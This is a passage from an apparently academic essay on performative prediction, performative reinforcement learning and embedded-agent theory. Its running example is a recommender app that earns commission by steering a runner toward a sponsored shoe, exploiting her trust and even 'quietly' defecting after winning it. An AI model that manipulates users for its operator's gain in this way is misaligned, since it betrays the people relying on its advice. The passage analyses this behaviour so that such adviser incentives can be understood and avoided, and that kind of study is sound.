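Research on *performative prediction* studies the same problem for models whose predictions change the data they will later meet. Let $D(\theta)$ be the distribution of the data after a company deploys model $\theta$, and let $\mathrm{Risk}(\theta', D(\theta))$ be the average loss of model $\theta'$ on those data. A model is *performatively optimal* if it minimises $\mathrm{Risk}(\theta, D(\theta))$, which includes its own effect. It is *performatively stable* if no other model does better on the data that it has produced:

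$$\theta \in \arg\min_{\theta'}\, \mathrm{Risk}(\theta', D(\theta))$$

A company that keeps retraining on its latest data is in effect searching for a stable model. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives $\varepsilon < c/\beta$ as a sufficient condition for repeated retraining to converge to a unique stable point. Here $\varepsilon$ is the most that the data can shift per unit of change in the model, $c$ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and $\beta$ is a limit on how quickly the loss's slope changes with the model and the data.

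In the anchoring experiments, the sensitivity of the joke ratings was only about 0.35, below the squared-error threshold of $c/\beta = 1$. The condition therefore holds, so when an adviser retrains on ratings it has influenced, its initial error soon disappears. If ratings moved by 1.2 stars for each star of change in the adviser's prediction, the error would grow instead.

With a sensitivity of 0.35, the stable prediction is the person's real opinion, which is also the optimal prediction. *Performative Prediction* (2020) proves that stable and optimal models are close together when the loss is sufficiently curved and changes only gradually with the data. Without such conditions they can be far apart, so *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) proposes minimising the performative risk directly, and identifies conditions that make it convex and so easier to minimise. For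 a fixed level of trust, the shoe app's income is a straight line in $p$, with no curvature. The closeness result therefore doesn't apply, and the stable and optimal policies are at opposite ends of the range.

#### Policies that change the environment

*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) extends these ideas to agents that act over time. Let $V_{\pi'}^{\pi}$ be the value of following $\pi$ in the environment that results from deploying $\pi'$. An optimal policy maximises $V_\pi^\pi$. A policy $\pi$ is stable if no policy $\pi'$ has a higher value than $\pi$ in the environment that results from deploying $\pi$, so that $V_\pi^\pi \geq V_\pi^{\pi'}$ for all $\pi'$. In a problem with one state, such as the shoe example, stability is equivalent to strong ratifiability.

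In the paper's example, an agent takes action $a$ with probability $\theta$ and earns $\tfrac12 - \varepsilon\theta$ from $a$ and $\tfrac12 + \varepsilon\theta$ from $b$. Always choosing $b$ is stable and earns $\tfrac12$ per step. Choosing $a$ one time in four earns an average of $\tfrac12 + \varepsilon/8$, because taking $a$ more often raises the payoff from $b$. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$ this average is 0.525, so the stable policy earns only 0.025 less per step.

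Mandal and colleagues prove that repeated retraining reaches a stable policy if the environment responds smoothly and the learner maximises reward minus a sufficiently large penalty. The penalty is $\lambda/2$ times the sum of the squares of the discounted frequencies with which the agent takes each action in each state, so it discourages the agent from relying on one action. With a discount rate of 0.9, their theorem would require a $\lambda$ of about 19,800 for the shoe app, which would make it recommend the two shoes almost equally often. A direct calculation shows that retraining in this example converges for any $\lambda$ above 0.02. Just above that value, the app settles near $p = 0.75$ and earns about 0.225. As the penalty grows, the app approaches $p = 0.5$ and a reward of 0.4. The penalty keeps the app away from $p = 1$, but the app always earns less than the 0.6 that an honest app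 would earn.

Later work has pursued both stable and optimal policies. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticises earlier methods for reaching only stable policies and seeks an algorithm that reaches an optimal one. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, points out that such algorithms need regularity conditions, and asks how much stability a learner can achieve with fewer assumptions.

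Mandal's learner produces a mixture of policies, and the environment responds to whichever one it draws. The mixture is *globally stable* if no single alternative policy would do better on average in the environments that these policies produce. It is *locally stable* if no alternative looks better when each state is weighted by how often the current policies visit it. Mandal proves that a learner can reach local stability however abruptly the environment responds. But local stability gives little weight to states that the current policies seldom reach, and he constructs a case in which a locally stable mixture is far from globally stable. A learner can reach global stability, up to some remaining gap, if the policy can change the transition probabilities only within a limited range.

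Even a guarantee that covers every possible reaction by the user is only a guarantee of stability. The shoe app at $p = 1$, for example, is both locally and globally stable.

### Can trust go into the state?

Someone who favours ordinary MDPs could reply that the shoe app simply lacks a variable for the runner's trust. Let $m$ be that trust, equal to her current adherence. Each sponsored recommendation moves $m$ a tenth of the way towards 0, and each unsponsored one moves it a tenth of the way towards 1. If she starts with full trust, an honest app keeps $m = 1$ and earns 0.6 every time. A single sponsored recommendation gains 0.4 immediately and lowers her trust to 0.9, after which it gradually recovers. With discount rate $\gamma$, the later loss is

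$$0.6 \times 0.1 \times (\gamma + 0.9\gamma^2 + 0.9^2\gamma^3 + \dots) = \frac{0.06\,\gamma}{1 - 0.9\,\gamma}$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$ the loss is about 0.54, so the app does better by staying honest. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the loss is only 0.28, and the app gains by exploiting her trust. Honesty becomes the better policy above about $\gamma = 0.95$. The reply therefore holds when she reacts to past advice, if the adviser plans far enough ahead.

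The reply fails if she anticipates the policy. Suppose the runner installs a new version of the app after reading exactly how it chooses shoes. She arrives with trust $m = 1-p$, and nothing the app recommends will change it. At every level of trust above zero, recommending the sponsored shoe earns $0.4m$ more than recommending the other, so a learner that observes $m$ still moves to $p = 1$. Adding $p$ to the state doesn't help, since no single recommendation changes $p$. The app could instead choose $p$ once and keep to it, but then it is valuing whole policies again. The company would also have to be bound by its choice, because after winning her trust with $p = 0$ it could earn 1 instead of 0.6 by quietly recommending the sponsored shoe.

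Much of what people hear about an adviser is how it has treated others. A model of all the users can include this in the state, for instance as the app's public reputation, and the planning argument then works again. Mandal notes that some research on performative prediction already lets people respond to the history of deployed models instead of only to the current one. A learner that treats each user separately would miss the effect of reputation, because a sponsored recommendation to one runner reduces the income from another. To anticipate the adviser's behaviour rather than react to its past, people need information about the rule itself, such as published code, or about the company's incentives. For example, a runner who learns that the app earns commission may distrust it before it has recommended anything.

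### Users who train the adviser

Users can also act strategically towards an adviser that learns from them. Bell and colleagues give the example of someone who would enjoy a cat video but doesn't click on it, because she expects that clicking would fill her recommendations with cats. Her choice depends on what she thinks the algorithm will learn from it as well as how much she would like the video.

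Shirali reports that Haupt and colleagues distinguish such strategic users from *myopic* ones, who consider only the present item, and predict that strategic users will exaggerate whatever sets them apart from people with other tastes. He cites empirical support from Haupt and colleagues and from Cen and colleagues. Bell and colleagues cite reports of human drivers bullying timid self-driving cars. This evidence supports the general claim that people adapt to how a system behaves, but it doesn't establish how much a reputation for sponsored advice lowers adherence, so the line $1-p$ remains an assumption.

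Strategic behaviour makes it harder to infer preferences. Suppose the runner would honestly give an easy run four stars and intervals two, but wants intervals occasionally for variety. If she knows that the app recommends only the session with the higher average rating, she may give intervals four stars as well to keep them from disappearing. Her ratings then suggest that she likes both equally. If the app's developers later guaranteed some variety, she could go back to two stars without losing intervals, and the app would appear to have changed her taste. A user model fitted to one recommender's records can therefore give wrong predictions for another, even if her preferences stay the same, because her ratings also depend on the recommender's policy.

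The remedy depends on who adapts to whom. In Shirali's model, the users commit to a way of behaving and the algorithm responds to it. In the shoe example, the app commits to a policy first and the runner responds. Both are *Stackelberg games* if the follower chooses the response that is best for itself. Newcomblike decision processes don't require the follower to do so, which suits human users, since most people have only a rough idea of how an algorithm works.

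### How far general theories of embedded agents reach

Most theories of embedded agency study how an agent can survive, predict or learn inside its world. Few include anyone who takes advice, which limits their use for modelling an adviser and a user who reason about each other.

*Markov Decision Processes with Embedded Agents* (Miles, 2021) comes closest to a ready-made extension of the MDP. It defines an agent by its sensors, its available actions and a "brain", a rule that chooses an action and updates itself. The transition function takes the state, the agents and their actions, and returns a new state and a new set of agents, so the world can damage an agent's memory or give it a new sensor. In one test, an agent crossing a grid may step on whisky, which permanently makes it explore at random 90% of the time. Ordinary Q-learning can't predict this harm. Miles's algorithm makes a restricted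 copy of the agent, exposes the copy to the whisky, tracks its rewards for a fixed period and adopts the change only if the copy does better. The agent usually avoided the whisky, but in one run the copy did well by luck and the algorithm adopted the change.

The model contains no human user. One test includes a "user" who alters files, but these alterations are random changes produced by the transition function. The model could represent an anticipating user, such as the runner, as a second agent with a sensor that reads the app's policy, because sensors may observe other agents, including their brains. Miles acknowledges that such definitions can become circular, as when two sensors each report the other's output. His copying method resembles a trial of a whole policy, but the shoe app would also need separate users for the copy. Otherwise, the copy's recommendations would affect the original's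 reputation.

In *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues let an environment simulate the agent and respond to what it *would* do. Such an environment is like the runner who anticipates the app's policy, but with perfect knowledge of that policy, although their aim is to measure whether agents reflect on themselves.

#### AIXI and agents that predict themselves

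AIXI, the idealised dualistic agent, treats its own actions as inputs from outside the world. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter study *Joint AIXI*, which instead treats actions and observations as one sequence and looks for programs that could have produced all of it. They prove that it can fail in a simple environment where each observation repeats the agent's last action, which resembles a user who always does exactly what she is told. For some sequences of actions, the joint probability it assigns to the correct observations shrinks to zero.

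The failure requires an adversary to choose the actions, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether Joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence itself. They also prove that a version whose probabilities always sum to 1 learns to predict any deterministic environment. It is an open question whether this extends to environments with random outcomes, such as a human user. Both theorems are about prediction, and neither models a person. An adviser that predicted the runner perfectly could still make the shoe app's mistake when choosing what to recommend.

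The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans and colleagues) also predict their own actions and use these predictions as evidence about the rest of the world. Each hypothesis is a *universe* that contains the agent and its environment. If the agent gives the true universe some initial probability (a *grain of truth*), its predictions converge to the truth even while other agents are learning. When several such agents interact, they converge to approximate *subjective embedded equilibria*, in which each does what is best given its beliefs, including those about how its behaviour is related to the others'. An agent playing a prisoner's dilemma against an identical copy can therefore expect the copy to cooperate if it cooperates itself.

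This kind of reasoning could help the shoe app, at least for a while. Suppose the app considers it equally likely that it is a version that recommends the sponsored shoe 10% of the time or one that does so 90% of the time. If it recommends the sponsored shoe, it is probably the 90% version, so it expects an adherence of $0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.18$. If it recommends the other shoe, it expects an adherence of 0.82 and an income of $0.6 \times 0.82 = 0.49$, so it chooses the other shoe. But if it became certain that it was the 10% version, its choice would no longer change its estimate of her trust, and the sponsored shoe would again look better, by 0.9 to 0.54. The app therefore still needs to compare policies, even if it can predict its own behaviour.

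Meulemans and colleagues model other artificial agents. A universe could include a human user only if one of the hypotheses described her correctly. To get a broad enough class of hypotheses, they use *reflective oracles*, a mathematical device that lets idealised agents reason about one another without contradiction. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) had used the same device to build a class of policies that includes every computable policy and the best responses to it. Agents that learn over this class in a suitable way approach a Nash equilibrium, in which none can gain much by changing its policy alone. As with stable policies, an equilibrium can still be bad for everyone in it. For example, two agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma may end up defecting for ever.

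#### An adviser smaller than its world

No real adviser has the unlimited computing power of these idealised agents. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, represent an agent as a finite machine running inside a world that can carry out any computation. They prove that if the outside world affects the machine's internal state only through the machine's inputs, the machine is equivalent to an agent in a partially observable MDP with infinitely many states. Being physically part of the world therefore doesn't by itself require a new kind of decision problem.

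Lewandowski and colleagues measure an agent's *interactivity*, which is roughly how complex its future behaviour can become while remaining predictable from its past. They prove that an agent's capacity limits its interactivity, and that an agent that stops learning has less of it. In their experiments, deep nonlinear networks had trouble sustaining interactivity, while deep linear networks sustained more of it as they grew.

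If a user keeps revising her view of an adviser, the adviser has a further reason to keep learning. A human user could form part of the surrounding world, but the theory doesn't distinguish her from the rest of it. Interactivity also depends only on the agent's own behaviour, so an app that pursued it would have no reason to recommend the right shoe.
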